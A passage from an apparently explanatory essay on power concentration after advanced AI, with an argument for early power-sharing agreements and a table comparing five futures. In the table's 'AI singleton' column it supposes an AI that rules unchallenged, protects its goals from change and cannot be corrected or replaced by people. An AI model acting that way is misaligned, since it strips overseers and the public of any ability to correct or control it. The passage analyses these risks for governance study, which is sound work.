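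The laundry owner would then have a good model but not the best one. She would depend on the courts and the opposition to use their better models on her behalf, much as she now depends on them to read intelligence reports she isn't allowed to see.

#### Agreeing before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before AI starts improving rapidly. If two countries each think they have an even chance of ending up with nearly everything, both may prefer to agree now to take half each. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. The same is true of companies, and of the laundry owner, who has more bargaining power while the city still needs her taxes.

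### The five futures side by side

The verdicts in this table are judgments, not forecasts, and each would change if the assumption beside it were false.

| | One company or state | International project | AI singleton | Concentrated production, universal access | Wide ownership and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Low risk, if nobody steals or copies its best model | Low risk, if no member trains models in secret | Very low risk, if the AI wants to protect people | Moderate risk, if safeguards work and open-weight models stay behind | High risk, if attack stays easier than defence |
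| **Abuse of power** | Very high risk, if AI replaces the people who could refuse orders | Moderate risk, if members can inspect and block one another | Low risk from people, if no group controls the AI | High risk, if companies can alter models without outside checks | Low risk, if owners don't all depend on the same suppliers |
| **War** | High risk until it wins, if rivals can see its lead coming | Low risk, if all the major powers join | Low risk once it rules, if nothing can challenge it | Moderate risk, if the companies' home states still compete | Moderate risk, if no state expects a rival to disarm it |
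| **Permanence of error** | High risk, if AI can enforce the leader's values indefinitely | Moderate risk, if its rules expire unless members renew them | Very high risk, if the AI protects its goals from change | Moderate risk, if people can switch to models with other values | Low risk, if communities stay different and people can move |
| **Division of gains** | Very unequal, if the leader has no need to share | Fairer between countries, if votes rather than money decide the shares | Possibly equal, if the AI's goals include equality | Wide use but unequal incomes, if few people own shares | Fairly equal, if people can't sell their shares |
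| **Human influence** | Little for outsiders, if the leader doesn't need their work | Some, if governments still depend on voters | Very little, if people can't correct or replace the AI | Some, if people can check their agents and overrule them | The most, if competition doesn't force people to delegate everything |
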